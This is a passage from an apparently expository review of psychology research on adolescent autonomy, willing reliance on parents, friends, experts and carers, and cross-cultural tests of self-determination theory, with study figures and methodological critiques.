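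Fousiani and colleagues used the same two scales to study how 658 Belgian and Greek adolescents behaved. Those whose parents promoted independence made more decisions alone (coefficients of 0.36 for mothers and 0.23 for fathers). Those whose mothers promoted volitional functioning reported more willing independence (0.36) but also more willing reliance (0.42), and the results for fathers were similar but smaller. Promoting independence also worked better when parents did it supportively. For fathers, it predicted independent decisions only if they also promoted volitional functioning. A boy whose father tells him to be independent may be less inclined to try if he expects his father to mock his mistakes.

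### Who decides, and why

*On the Association between Adolescent Autonomy and Psychosocial Functioning* (2012) is the most direct test of the four cases. Van Petegem, Beyers and colleagues asked 707 Belgian secondary-school students who decides at home and why. The 20 issues included what to wear, whether to see friends their parents disliked, and whether to smoke. For each issue, students chose an answer from 1 ("my parents alone") to 5 ("I alone"), with a joint decision in the middle.

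Each student then listed the three issues on which they had the most say and rated possible reasons for deciding those issues alone. The reasons were of three types: identified (the decision was personally important), introjected (they would feel bad otherwise), and external (others forced them to). Students also listed the three issues on which they had the least say and rated possible reasons for depending on their parents.

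How much students decided for themselves correlated only weakly with their motives (between −0.19 and 0.09). The researchers then used independence and all six kinds of motive together to predict wellbeing (self-esteem combined with depressive symptoms), problem behaviour (alcohol abuse combined with rule-breaking), and intimacy (closeness to a best friend or romantic partner).

Students who willingly relied on their parents had higher wellbeing (0.29) and less problem behaviour (−0.18). Those who relied on them out of guilt or shame had lower wellbeing (−0.26), and those who did so under outside pressure had more problem behaviour (0.28). Willing independence predicted more intimacy (0.30) but not higher wellbeing. Students forced into independence by others had lower wellbeing (−0.26) and less intimacy (−0.15). When all these motives were taken into account, making more decisions alone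 predicted more problem behaviour (0.33) and none of the other outcomes.

These figures compare motives within a population and do not sort the students into four types. The same girl can decide willingly about her clothes and give in under pressure about going out, and her answers count towards both results. The issues also differ, because each student picked the ones on which she or he was most and least independent. The coefficients therefore do not show that a girl who willingly chooses her own school subjects would be happier if she willingly let her mother choose. The survey also has the usual weaknesses of self-reports collected at one time.

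Willing reliance on parents also overlapped with guilt more than the theory might suggest. Identified and introjected reasons for relying on parents correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.29 for the same kinds of reasons for deciding alone. Van Petegem and colleagues suggest that a teenager who values her relationship with her parents may also feel guilty about ignoring their advice. If so, teenagers will often report both motives for the same act of reliance, and the benefit comes from the motive they endorse.

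Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues repeated the study with 573 Chinese tenth-graders from Shanghai and a rural area for *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents* (2013). They added academic issues, such as whether to attend after-school courses, and combined the three kinds of motive into an index that resembles the relative autonomy index:

Index = (3 × identified) − introjected − (2 × external)

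Suppose a pupil rates her identified reasons for following her parents' decisions at 4 out of 5, her introjected reasons at 2 and her external reasons at 1. Her index is (3 × 4) − 2 − (2 × 1), or 8. If she rated her external reasons at 4 as well, the index would fall to 2.

How much pupils decided alone did not predict their wellbeing (−0.02). A higher index predicted greater wellbeing, both for decisions they left to their parents (0.26) and for decisions they made alone (0.13). These relationships did not differ detectably between pupils with more and less collectivist values. The model explained 12 per cent of the differences in wellbeing.

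Chen and colleagues found that satisfaction of the three needs could statistically explain the link between motives and wellbeing. This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because their measure of need satisfaction includes statements like "I can do what I am really interested in", which are close to the motives themselves. Unexpectedly, pupils who decided alone partly to avoid feeling bad, an introjected reason, reported more need satisfaction, but only if they also valued deciding for themselves. The index does not show this, because it gives introjected motivation the same fixed negative weight as the relative autonomy index does.

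### How the two develop with age

For his 2001 doctoral thesis, Beyers followed 309 adolescents and measured their independence from their parents at 13, 15 and 17. It rose throughout, but the increase between 15 and 17 was only 31 per cent of the increase between 13 and 15. By his estimates, none of them became less independent over the four years. A Spanish study also found a rise through adolescence, but then a fall between 18 and 22, when young people may feel secure enough in their independence to turn back to their parents.

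About half of Beyers's sample separated from their parents gradually. The other half were already as independent at 13 as the gradual group would be at 15, and they had more stress and deviant behaviour. Independence scores were associated with distress and deviance only in this early group. Beyers and colleagues attribute this to too much independence too soon. But the questionnaire was a short version of Steinberg and Silverberg's scale, which Ryan and Lynch had argued measures detachment. Many in the early group may not have trusted their parents, in which case the finding concerns bad relationships more than early independence. The evidence that independence rises with age doesn't depend on this scale, since other researchers have found that adolescents make more of their decisions alone as they get older.

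Self-determination theorists expect autonomy to develop differently. They think people need it at every age but get better at acting in line with their values. Beyers and colleagues cite studies in which adolescents' autonomy increased, and in which older adults gave more self-endorsed reasons even for voting and paying taxes. The Belgian survey of who makes decisions fits both patterns. Older students made more decisions alone (a correlation of 0.26 with age), and they had slightly stronger identified reasons both for doing so and for relying on their parents (0.13 each). They seem to have relied on their parents less often but a little more willingly, although a survey taken at one time cannot show that any individual changed this way.

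The theories also differ on whether parents should wait before promoting independence. If Blos's followers are right, encouraging it should help people in their late teens more than younger adolescents, who may experience it as rejection. Soenens and colleagues' results somewhat support this prediction, with positive correlations for the university students and almost none for the pupils. Promotion of volitional functioning predicted better adjustment in both age groups, as self-determination theory implies.

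### The case for independence

Some effects of independence do not seem to depend on the motive for it. The clearest example is its link with problem behaviour among the Belgian students, which remained after the researchers took all six motives into account. Sanford Dornbusch and colleagues had found in 1985 and 1990 that American adolescents who made decisions alone had more behaviour problems. A boy can willingly make his own decisions about alcohol and still make bad ones, and involved parents may stop him. Problem behaviour could also lead to independence, if parents give up trying to influence a teenager who keeps breaking their rules.

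This link may be strong partly because the questions overlap with the problem behaviour the researchers were trying to predict. A student who says that he alone decides whether to smoke or hit people has come close to describing such behaviour. However, Van Petegem and colleagues report a similar pattern when they looked at each area of life separately, including personal matters such as clothes, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole link.

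Other researchers have found that the link between deciding alone and adjustment depends heavily on the area of life. In several studies that Van Petegem and colleagues review, adolescents who decided for themselves about personal matters, such as clothes and free time, had higher wellbeing. Those who decided alone about moral and conventional matters, such as whether to keep promises, were worse adjusted. The Belgian survey did not find this difference, but its questions for some areas were too unreliable to test it well. Decisions that parents and adolescents made together consistently went with good adjustment, a pattern that tends to be missed when independence is simply contrasted with reliance. None of this earlier work measured motives, so part of the benefit of choosing one's own clothes may arise because teenagers usually want to choose them.

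Independence could also help people indirectly by making autonomy easier. Evie Kins and colleagues studied 224 Belgians, with an average age of nearly 23, who lived either with their parents or away from them. Those who lived away were more satisfied with their living situation (0.23), and more satisfied people had higher overall wellbeing (0.26). When the researchers added people's motives for living where they did, the effect of the living situation was no longer significant, and autonomous motivation became the strongest predictor of wellbeing.

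Living away from parents correlated at 0.39 with autonomous motivation, so where people live may matter as well as whether they chose it. If moving out makes people's motives more autonomous by giving them more chances to live as they want, a model that holds those motives constant leaves out this benefit and can show no effect of independence. Beyers and colleagues accept that the living situation may contribute indirectly for this reason. The correlation could equally arise because people who already felt free to choose were more likely to move out. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure the same people's motives before and after they left home.

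The same problem affects the Belgian and Chinese surveys of family decisions. In both, adolescents endorsed their reasons for deciding alone considerably more than their reasons for relying on their parents (averages of 4.05 and 3.23 out of 5 in Belgium, and 4.18 and 2.95 in China). Willing reliance on parents predicts wellbeing in both countries, but adolescents apparently find it easier to act willingly when they make the decision themselves.

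## Relying on others willingly

Belgian and Chinese teenagers who willingly left decisions to their parents tended to have higher wellbeing than those who did so under pressure. Self-determination theorists think the same is true of adults, and of other kinds of reliance, such as seeking comfort, taking advice and accepting physical care. They claim that people rely more on those who support their autonomy, that people who rely more on others have higher wellbeing, and that reliance raises wellbeing because it is willing. The first two claims could be true even if willingness matters little, because comfort and good advice may help people whatever their motive for seeking them.

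To test whether willingness matters, researchers have to ask people why they rely on others, and few have done so.

### Whom students turn to

*On the interpersonal regulation of emotions* (Ryan, La Guardia and colleagues, 2005) stud­ied "emotional reliance", the readiness to turn to others at emotional moments. Its questionnaire has ten statements about whom a person would turn to. Eight describe difficult moments, such as feeling overwhelmed by responsibilities, and two describe good ones, such as having good news. In the first of three studies, 195 undergraduates rated each statement from 1 to 5 for their mother, father, best friend and roommate, and for "no one". They relied most on their best friend (an average of 4.36), then their mother (3.81), roommate (3.45) and father (3.24). The average for "no one" was 2.15.

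Students' overall reliance on others correlated at 0.29 with a wellbeing score that combined vitality with low levels of depression and anxiety. Turning to "no one" correlated at 0.19 with depressive symptoms and at −0.25 with vitality. These correlations are modest: one of 0.29 accounts for about 8 per cent of the differences in wellbeing. They are also ambiguous, because a student may rely little on others either because she dislikes doing so or because the people she knows are cold or untrustworthy. In the second case, her unhappiness may have more to do with those people than with her reluctance to confide.

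The students also rated how much each parent supported their autonomy and how much each tried to control them. Because some people turn to everyone, Ryan and colleagues adjusted for each student's general level of reliance when measuring reliance on a particular parent. Students relied more on mothers and fathers who supported their autonomy (correlations of 0.57 and 0.50) and less on those who were controlling (−0.29 and −0.23). A mother's autonomy support had almost no relation to reliance on the father (0.04), nor did a father's to reliance on the mother (0.02), so the correlations are unlikely to come from cheerful students who rate everyone highly.

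This is good evidence that people rely more on those who support their autonomy, but the questions about reliance and autonomy support overlap. One of the statements about autonomy support was "My mother listens to my opinion or perspective when I've got a problem", and a student who never takes her problems to her mother can hardly agree with it. Relying on someone could also lead to more support from them, because a mother whose son confides in her has more opportunities to listen.

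### Why an older scale gave the opposite result

In 1977 Robert Hirschfeld and colleagues published a questionnaire on interpersonal dependency, with one part also called "emotional reliance". They found that dependency, as they measured it, was associated with psychological disorder. Ryan and colleagues argue that Hirschfeld's statements measure fear more than reliance. One is about imagining the worst when a loved one is late, and another is "Disapproval by someone I care about is very painful to me". A woman who lies awake worrying that her sister is annoyed with her scores high on Hirschfeld's scale whether or not she ever phones her, whereas the newer scale gives a high score to a woman who phones her sister after a bad day.

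Among the 195 students, who completed both questionnaires, the two measures of emotional reliance were practically uncorrelated (−0.03), although they share a name. Hirschfeld's questionnaire also has a part called "assertion of autonomy", with statements such as "I don't need anyone". This part correlated at −0.23 with the newer measure of reliance and at 0.43 with turning to "no one". It therefore seems to measure a kind of detachment, much as Ryan and Lynch had argued about the emotional autonomy scale for adolescents.

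In their answers about attachment, students who relied more on others were more secure in their relationships (0.31) and avoided closeness less (−0.31). Reliance had no relation to a wish to merge completely with another person (−0.01). At least for these students, the results count against the suspicion that Ryan and colleagues made reliance look healthy by leaving out a tendency to cling to others.

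### One person, several relationships

People differ in how much they rely on others in general, but each person also relies on some people more than others. In Ryan and colleagues' second study, 160 undergraduates described up to four relationships each, with their mother, father, romantic partner and best friend. Differences between students accounted for only 29 per cent of the variation in reliance. The other 71 per cent came from differences among each student's relationships or from measurement error. Calling a student "a dependent person" therefore describes her only partly, because she may tell her best friend everything and her father almost nothing.

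For each relationship, students also rated how well it satisfied their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. In all four kinds of relationship, they relied more on the people who satisfied their needs better (coefficients of 0.64 to 0.76). Because the study compared each student's own relationships with one another, a generally trusting or cheerful temperament can't explain this. But the researchers combined the three needs into a single score, so the study does not show how much of the effect is due to autonomy. It could be due mainly to relatedness, for example if a student relies on a friend because the friend is fond of her.

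Studies of friends and couples have found similar results. La Guardia and Patrick, in *Self-Determination Theory as a Fundamental Theory of Close Relationships*, describe a 2006 study of close friends by Deci and colleagues, in which people who received more autonomy support from a friend relied on that friend more. Those who gave more autonomy support also had higher wellbeing, even after accounting for the support they received. In a 14-day diary study of dating couples, La Guardia found that when something had gone wrong between them, people whose partners supported their needs more were more likely to talk openly and reconnect, and less likely to retaliate or withdraw. The diary has the advantage of recording how people responded to real incidents, whereas the emotional reliance questionnaire asks what they would do.

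In the second study too, students who relied more on others reported greater wellbeing. Reliance correlated at 0.47 with life satisfaction, 0.26 with vitality and −0.30 with depressive symptoms. It predicted overall wellbeing with a coefficient of 0.33, which fell to 0.08 when the researchers added need satisfaction to the model. They conclude that relying on people helps by satisfying the three needs.

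To reach this conclusion, however, Ryan and colleagues treat need satisfaction both as the reason people rely on someone and as the result of relying on them. Both could be true, since people confide in sympathetic friends and confiding deepens the friendship. But students filled in all the questionnaires on one occasion, so the data can't separate these two effects or show how large either is. Reliance and need satisfaction may also both be signs of a good relationship, and the relationship itself may be what makes students happier.

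### The same question in four countries

In their third study, Ryan and colleagues gave a four-item version of the questionnaire to 557 students in the United States, Russia, Turkey and South Korea. They expected average reliance to differ between countries, partly because some researchers had suggested that people in collectivist cultures regard talking about their feelings as selfish or immature. They expected the link between reliance and wellbeing to be similar in all four countries.

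| Country | Students | Reliance on family (1 to 5) | Reliance on friends (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 195 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Russia | 159 | 4.03 | 3.90 |
| Turkey | 94 | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| South Korea | 109 | 3.16 | 3.61 |

Korean students relied on their families least, although the researchers considered Korea the most collectivist of the four countries. So a culture that values family loyalty does not necessarily encourage people to go to their families with their problems.

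Across the whole sample, students who relied more on their family or friends had higher wellbeing (0.19 for family and 0.16 for friends). Ryan and colleagues tested whether either link differed between countries and found one difference in six comparisons, which was that reliance on friends was more strongly linked to wellbeing in the United States than in the other three countries. They emphasise the similarity between countries, which is fair, but with 94 Turkish and 109 Korean students they could easily have missed moderate differences. One of their wellbeing measures, a scale of self-actualisation, was also unreliable in every country except perhaps the United States (its reliability was 0.64 there and 0.40 to 0.50 elsewhere).

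This study draws on the same data collection as a 2003 article by Valery Chirkov and colleagues on autonomy and culture. Reviews sometimes cite both in support of self-determination theory. The two articles address different questions, but their results come from the same students, so an unusual sample would affect both.

### What "willing" means in these studies

Ryan and colleagues describe emotional reliance as "willingness" to turn to others, but their questionnaire measures readiness to rely, not the motive for it. Their use of the word therefore does not mean that all three studies support the claim that reliance helps because it is willing. For example, two sons might both phone their mother after losing a job, one because talking to her helps and the other because he thinks a good son keeps nothing from his mother, though he dreads the call. Both would agree that they would turn to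 her and get the same score, although only the first would be relying on her autonomously.

The best direct evidence remains the Belgian survey of family decisions, in which willing reliance on parents went with higher wellbeing and reliance out of guilt or shame went with lower wellbeing. These opposite results suggest that whether reliance is good for people depends on their motive. But the survey was about who makes decisions at home, and an adult who seeks comfort from a friend may be relying on others in a different way from a teenager who lets her parents set her curfew.

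Ryan and colleagues did find one result that hints at a role for motive. In the second study, students who relied heavily on a mother who did not satisfy their needs had the lowest wellbeing, while those who relied little on such a mother did comparatively well. The researchers suggest that students can usually avoid an unhelpful friend or partner, but some may feel compelled to turn to their mother however she responds. That would be pressured reliance, though nobody asked the students whether they felt compelled. Ryan and colleagues had not predicted the pattern and did not find it for fathers, partners or best friends, so it could be due to chance, and they call for replication.

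### Following an expert's advice

Taking advice is a useful test because many people think of it as the opposite of autonomy. Henry Murray, for example, described the need for autonomy as a need to resist influence and go one's own way. He wrote that a person with a strong need for autonomy would tend to avoid regular employment and "to look on marriage as a form of bondage". Koestner and Losier (1996), in *Distinguishing Reactive versus Reflective Autonomy*, call Murray's version reactive autonomy. They use "reflective autonomy" for self-determination theory's version, in which a person weighs outside influences against her own interests and values and then decides.

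Researchers measure reactive autonomy with a list of adjectives, giving higher scores to people who describe themselves as independent or assertive and lower scores to those who choose "suggestible". They measure reflective autonomy by describing situations briefly and asking people how likely they would be to respond in ways that show choice, pressure or helplessness. Koestner and Losier found that the two measures were only loosely related. In earlier studies they review, people high in reactive autonomy were more likely to drop out of counselling, drug addiction treatment and college. People high in reflective autonomy were more likely to stay in a weight-loss programme and keep the weight off.

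In *To follow expert advice when making a decision*, Koestner et al. (1999) tested this difference in the laboratory. Participants could win money by betting on horse races, using each horse's past performance and recommendations from experts. The researchers varied how credible the experts looked by changing how often their earlier predictions had supposedly been right. Participants higher in reflective autonomy were more likely to follow the credible experts, while those higher in reactive autonomy were less likely to, especially after losing their first race.

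So in at least one situation, people who were more autonomous in the theory's sense relied on others more. This makes sense if autonomy involves responding to reasons, because an expert's good record is a reason to listen to her. However, the experiment did not measure wellbeing, and the researchers could vary the experts' credibility but not the participants' personalities. People may also refuse advice because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they know better, rather than out of defiance. Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich's *Some people heed advice less than others* reports three studies in which 793 participants estimated quantities and could revise their estimates after receiving advice. People higher in agency, a broad trait that includes assertiveness, took less advice because they thought themselves more competent.

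*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (2020) reports a series of experiments in which people making difficult decisions preferred experts who told them what to do over experts who left the decision entirely to them. The preference held in medicine and in other areas where the adviser knows much more than the person seeking advice. Doctors did not expect it. "Autonomy" in the title means having sole responsibility for the decision, which is a form of independence. A patient who prefers to be told may endorse relying on her doctor, or she may be trying to avoid blaming herself if the treatment fails, and we can't tell which from the preference alone.

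*Deferring to expertise whilst maintaining autonomy*, a philosophical paper on medical decisions, argues that depending on an expert does not in itself threaten autonomy. The threat comes from how hard patients find it to do anything except defer. A patient who could easily get a second opinion but doesn't has shown some trust in her doctor. If the nearest other specialist is 300 kilometres away, an observer can infer very little about her motives from her following the doctor's advice.

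### Care that people cannot do without

Nursing-home residents are a more demanding test, because many of them need help to wash, dress and eat. If autonomy required independence, very few of them could be autonomous. Kasser and Ryan (1999), in *The relation of psychological needs for autonomy and relatedness*, interviewed 50 residents and found that those who felt that staff, relatives and friends supported their autonomy had higher wellbeing. Residents' personal autonomy was also related to whether they were still alive a year later. But the sample was very small, and illness could explain the link with survival, since residents in poor health are more likely to die and probably find it harder to live as they want.

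In *Longitudinal associations of autonomy, relatedness, and competence* (2018), a Dutch team followed 128 physically frail residents with an average age of 85. They measured satisfaction of the three needs first, and depressive feelings and life satisfaction five to eight months later. All three needs predicted both outcomes, autonomy most strongly, and only autonomy predicted life satisfaction once the researchers took the other needs into account. Because the team measured autonomy first, a good mood on a single day can't have raised both scores, but some residents may already have been depressed at the start and felt less autonomous as a result.

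Old people who depend on a nursing home may also be reluctant to criticise it. Custers, Westerhof and colleagues (2013), in *Need fulfillment in the nursing home*, note that residents usually report high satisfaction, while researchers who observe daily life in the homes find a more mixed picture. They therefore compared residents' own reports with the judgements of trained observers who watched videos of their care. A resident who praises the staff to an interviewer may mean it, or she may have stopped expecting anyone to ask when she wants to get up.

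These studies support the idea that people who rely heavily on others can still differ in autonomy, and that the difference matters to them. They do not compare residents who accept help willingly with those who accept it under pressure, so they don't show whether willingness makes receiving care go well.

The helper's motive seems to matter too. In *When Helping Helps* (2010), Netta Weinstein and Ryan used a diary study and several experiments to compare people who helped because they wanted to with people who helped because they felt they had to. Willing helpers had higher wellbeing afterwards, and so did the people they helped. One of the experiments manipulated the helpers' motivation, which gives much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey can. But this evidence is about the helper's motivation, not whether the recipient relied on help willingly. Someone may willingly ask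 her brother for a lift and still have a miserable journey because he gives it grudgingly.

In *The Dependency Paradox in Close Relationships* (2007), Brooke Feeney examined how relying on a partner affects a person's independence over time. She studied couples through questionnaires, observation and laboratory tasks, and followed some of them for six months. People whose partners accepted their dependence in times of need were later more independent in pursuing their own goals. Feeney explains this through attachment theory, which holds that people explore more confidently when they know someone will be there if things go wrong. The finding counts against the common worry that supporting people makes them helpless. But Feeney measured how partners responded to dependence, not whether the people who depended on them endorsed their own reasons for doing so.

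### Disabled people who direct their own assistants

Activists in the independent living movement, which began in the United States around 1970, use "independence" in a way that seems to contradict its ordinary meaning. Many of them would call a woman independent if she cannot dress herself without an assistant but decides when to get up, what to wear and whom to hire. By the definition used here, she relies on another person for physical help but not for decisions. If she endorses the arrangement, self-determination theorists would call it autonomous reliance. Up to this point, they and the activists agree about her life and differ only over whether to call it "independent".

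Assistive technology can serve people badly when its designers take "autonomy" to mean doing things without help. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology, such as communication devices for people who cannot speak, and found that researchers often wrote "autonomy" when they meant using a device without anyone's help. One smartwatch system, designed to promote children's autonomy, reduced their parents' involvement even though some children preferred to manage their routines with a parent. Some wheelchair users chose to have a carer do a task because using the technology themselves was not worth the effort. A designer who counts only tasks completed alone would record the carer's help as a failure.

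Jang and colleagues think that self-determination theory corrects this mistake but leaves out power. They propose the term "relational sovereignty" for a disabled person's recognised authority to decide when to rely on others and on what terms. They redefine dependence as the lack of this authority. By that definition, a person can be dependent while acting alone, for example if she has to use a video-calling system that cuts her off whenever she stutters and gives her no way to change it.

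Autonomy and relational sovereignty, which is authority over the terms of the help one receives, can each exist without the other. A man may have a generous budget for assistants and full authority over how to spend it, but refuse to hire anyone because he is ashamed of needing help. He has relational sovereignty, but his refusal is controlled by shame and so is not autonomous. A woman may get help from an agency that chooses her assistants and decides when they come. The assistants are kind, the times suit her, and she is glad of the help. By her own account she relies on them autonomously, but she lacks relational sovereignty, because the agency could halve her hours next month and she could do nothing about it.

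Self-determination theorists could reply that authority is a cause of autonomy, not part of it. People who cannot change the terms on which they receive help will usually come to feel pressured, and the theorists' questionnaires should detect this. That reply is reasonable about how she feels now, but it does not address her risk, which exists whether or not she ever feels it. Jang and colleagues cite research on people with intellectual disabilities and their personal assistants, in which the same arrangements gave people a sense of belonging and left them vulnerable to the assistants' schedules and attitudes.

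Their evidence can't show how common these situations are, or whether authority over the terms predicts wellbeing better than autonomy does. One of the researchers chose the 90 papers from a set of 605 because they covered independence and interdependence extensively, and then extracted the concepts from them. This is a sensible way to develop a distinction, but testing it would require measuring authority and autonomy separately in the same people.

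### Poor households and their patrons

Joseph Devine, Laura Camfield and Ian Gough tested theories of autonomy against life in Bangladesh in *Autonomy or Dependence – or Both?* (2008). Many poor households there depend on a patron, such as a landowner or a local political leader. The patron may provide work, lend money after a bad harvest, or speak to the police on a family's behalf, and in return he expects labour and loyalty. The three researchers argue that people in Bangladesh value autonomy but pursue it largely through such relationships, rather than by freeing themselves from dependence.

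A day labourer might work for his patron at harvest time for less than the usual wage because the patron will lend him rice in the lean months. If the patron would have him beaten for working elsewhere, his motivation is external. If he respects the patron and thinks that people who help each other through bad years owe each other loyalty, he may endorse the relationship and rely on the patron autonomously. The most common case is probably between these two. The labourer fully endorses his motive, which is to feed his children, but wishes he had another way to do it.

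The labourer, like the robbery victim who hands over his wallet, does the best he can with bad options. But a robber creates the danger he offers to remove, while a patron may offer real protection against floods and hunger he did not cause. Some patrons, though, help keep the alternatives bad, for instance by controlling who gets land or government relief. A questionnaire about the labourer's motives would not show whether his patron only protects him from poverty or also profits from keeping him poor, unless the labourer had noticed this himself.

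The case also makes it harder to attribute the benefits of reliance to willingness. A family with a patron may be better off than one without because it has rice in the lean months, whether or not the father resents asking for it. Self-determination theorists can accept this and still predict that, among families who receive the same help, those who rely on their patron willingly will be happier. None of the studies described here tested that prediction, and it would be difficult to test because the patrons whom people rely on willingly probably also treat them better.

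Relying on a patron has drawbacks even for someone who does it willingly. The development scholar Geof Wood called these arrangements a "Faustian bargain", in which poor people gain security now by giving up the chance of a less dependent life later. A labourer who has to be available whenever his patron calls cannot easily take a better job in town, even if he likes his patron. He can rely on his patron autonomously and still have good reason to want a second employer in the village, or a bank that would lend to him.

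## Autonomy and individualism across cultures

Self-determination theorists have mostly worked in North America and western Europe, where many people admire those who think and act independently. Critics suspect that the theorists have mistaken this local ideal for a universal human need.

Markus and Kitayama (1991), in *Culture and the Self*, argue that people's understanding of the self varies across cultures. They consider an independent view typical of much of the United States and western Europe. People with this view see themselves as separate individuals and explain what they do mainly by their own thoughts, feelings and preferences. Markus and Kitayama consider an interdependent view typical of Japan and many other cultures in Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern Europe. People with this view understand themselves through their relationships and organise what they do largely around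 what others think, feel and expect.

On this account, people with interdependent selves still have opinions and preferences. But they see these as varying with the situation, and part of growing up is learning to restrain them for the sake of others. Markus and Kitayama say such people understand their autonomy as "secondary to, and constrained by, the primary task of interdependence". If people can live well while putting their own preferences second, autonomy may not be something everyone needs. And if they don't see their private preferences as their real selves, it may make little sense to ask whether an action comes from the self.

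The argument about putting one's preferences second works only if autonomy means independence or individualism, which gives a person's own goals priority over the group's. Markus and Kitayama treat "autonomous" as another label for the independent self, but self-determination theorists use it to mean that a person endorses what they are doing. A man in Seoul who turns down a job abroad to look after his parents acts autonomously if he believes that children owe this to their parents, even though he would have enjoyed the job. If he stays only because his relatives would shame him for leaving, his motivation is controlled. The motivation of an American student who works hard at being original because her friends despise conformists is also controlled, even though her behavior looks individualist.

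Markus and Kitayama describe the restraint of private opinions as voluntary and as part of an ideal of maturity, so a person could endorse it. Their doubt about what counts as the self is harder to answer because it applies to endorsement as well as independence.

### When mothers choose the puzzle

Critics most often cite the experiments in Iyengar and Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), which compared American children of European and of Asian descent. In the first experiment, children aged seven to nine either chose one of six activities or worked on one that someone else had chosen for them. Zuckerman, in notes on a talk by Iyengar, describes the activities as anagrams and says that some children were told their mothers had chosen. For others, the experimenter chose. The Anglo-American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and the Asian American children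 when they thought their mothers had chosen.

In the second experiment, ten- and eleven-year-olds played a computer game that taught mathematics. The choices were trivial, such as which icon to use as a game piece. Children who could not choose received the icons other children had picked, and were told that the choices came from either their classmates or younger pupils at a rival school. European American children learned more and were more motivated when they chose for themselves than when either group chose for them. Asian American children did best when their classmates had chosen, less well when they chose for themselves, and worst when the rival school had chosen.

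In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar (2001) conclude that personal choice matters less to people from interdependent cultures. They think such people are most motivated by actions initiated by a group they belong to. If so, psychologists may have to reconsider the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, since doing something to fit in with others would no longer automatically count as extrinsic.

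Self-determination theorists can accept that choice matters less to some children and still explain the results by endorsement. A girl may trust her mother to know which anagrams she will like, or want to please her out of affection. In either case, she can endorse doing anagrams she did not choose. Endorsement would also explain why children were so discouraged when pupils at a rival school chose for them, although Hernandez and Iyengar's account predicts that too.

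How hard the children worked doesn't show whether they endorsed their mother's choice, because people can also work hard under pressure. Researchers would have to ask each child why she was doing the puzzle, with possible answers ranging from "my mother would be upset if I didn't" to "I think she picked a good one". They should ask before measuring motivation, so that enjoying the puzzle does not affect the answers. If endorsement explains the results, Asian American children who accepted their mother's choice should do better than those who were afraid of disappointing her. If the children who were afraid did just as well and were just as happy, that would count against the theory.

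Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, came close to this comparison by measuring autonomy separately from choice. In three studies, each of 48 to 58 Chinese children, having a choice mattered less to children who were emotionally close to the adult who chose for them. But according to a summary by Pan, Gauvain and Schwartz (2013), autonomy benefited the children's academic motivation whatever their relationship with their teachers. Self-determination theory predicts this pattern. However, an experimenter can give a child a choice much more easily than a feeling of endorsement, so the findings on autonomy are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the findings on choice.

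*The Chinese Classroom Paradox* found that Chinese children perceived the same teacher behaviours as less controlling than American children did, and reported more motivation in class. In both countries, children who were close to their teachers also saw the behaviours as less controlling, and internalisation statistically explained part or all of the link between closeness and motivation. The number of orders a teacher gave would therefore be a poor measure of how pressured the pupils felt.

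### Reasons for following cultural practices

Valery Chirkov and colleagues tested the distinction between autonomy and individualism directly in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003). They surveyed 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, largely the same students as in the study of emotional reliance.

The students considered six behaviours for each of four kinds of practice. The practices were either individualist or collectivist, and either "horizontal", which treats people as equals, or "vertical", which involves competition or putting the group above oneself. The students rated external, introjected, identified and integrated reasons why they did or would do each behaviour, and the researchers combined the ratings into a relative autonomy index.

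*Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism* (Chirkov, 2008) gives the averages and those for 127 Brazilian and 142 Canadian students from a later study. The table shows one example of each kind of practice.

| Country | Cultivating a personal identity (horizontal individualism) | Maintaining harmony in one's groups (horizontal collectivism) | Seeking work that involves competition (vertical individualism) | Sacrificing self-interest for the group (vertical collectivism) |
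|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5.48 | 4.47 | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Russia | 5.18 | 4.13 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| Turkey | 5.41 | 5.44 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
| United States | 4.62 | 3.65 | 0.69 | −0.71 |
| Brazil | 6.11 | 6.05 | 3.56 | 5.12 |
| Canada | 3.86 | 4.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Students had autonomous reasons for harmony as well as for the individualist practices, which is evidence that autonomy is not the same thing as individualism. Korean students had more autonomous reasons for cultivating a personal identity than American students did. In every country, students felt more autonomous about the horizontal practices than about the vertical ones. American students' reasons for competing were only slightly more autonomous than controlled, although competition is usually thought of as very American.

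In all four original countries, students with more autonomous reasons had higher wellbeing. This was a fair test of the theory, because wellbeing in South Korea could have been unrelated to students' reasons, or related only to their reasons for individualist practices. But because the researchers asked why students "would" do something, a student who never sacrifices her interests for a group had to imagine why she might, and she may simply have imagined being forced to.

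### Comparisons of needs and support

Studies of autonomy support also test the theory. Chirkov and Ryan, in *Parent and Teacher Autonomy-Support in Russian and U.S. Adolescents*, reason that autonomy support should not predict wellbeing or motivation in a culture where people do not need autonomy. They chose Russia because researchers had long described it as relatively authoritarian. Among 236 high-school students, the Russians reported less autonomy support from both parents and teachers than the Americans did. Parents' support nevertheless predicted wellbeing in both countries, with a coefficient of 0.39.

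A later comparison of 239 Brazilian and Canadian university students produced similar coefficients for parents' support, 0.36 in Brazil and 0.35 in Canada. The results for parents are much more convincing than those for teachers, whose support did not significantly predict wellbeing in Russia or the United States and predicted it only weakly in Brazil and Canada (0.17 and 0.20). Chirkov's claim that the two studies "unequivocally" support the theory is therefore too strong.

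In a study published in 2015, Beiwen Chen and colleagues surveyed just over a thousand people, mostly young adults, in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfaction of each of the three needs predicted wellbeing, and frustration of each predicted ill-being, to a similar degree in all four countries. These links did not depend on how much people said they wanted the needs satisfied. This supports the theory's claim that people benefit from having these needs met whether or not they desire it, and it counts against the idea that autonomy helps only those who value it.

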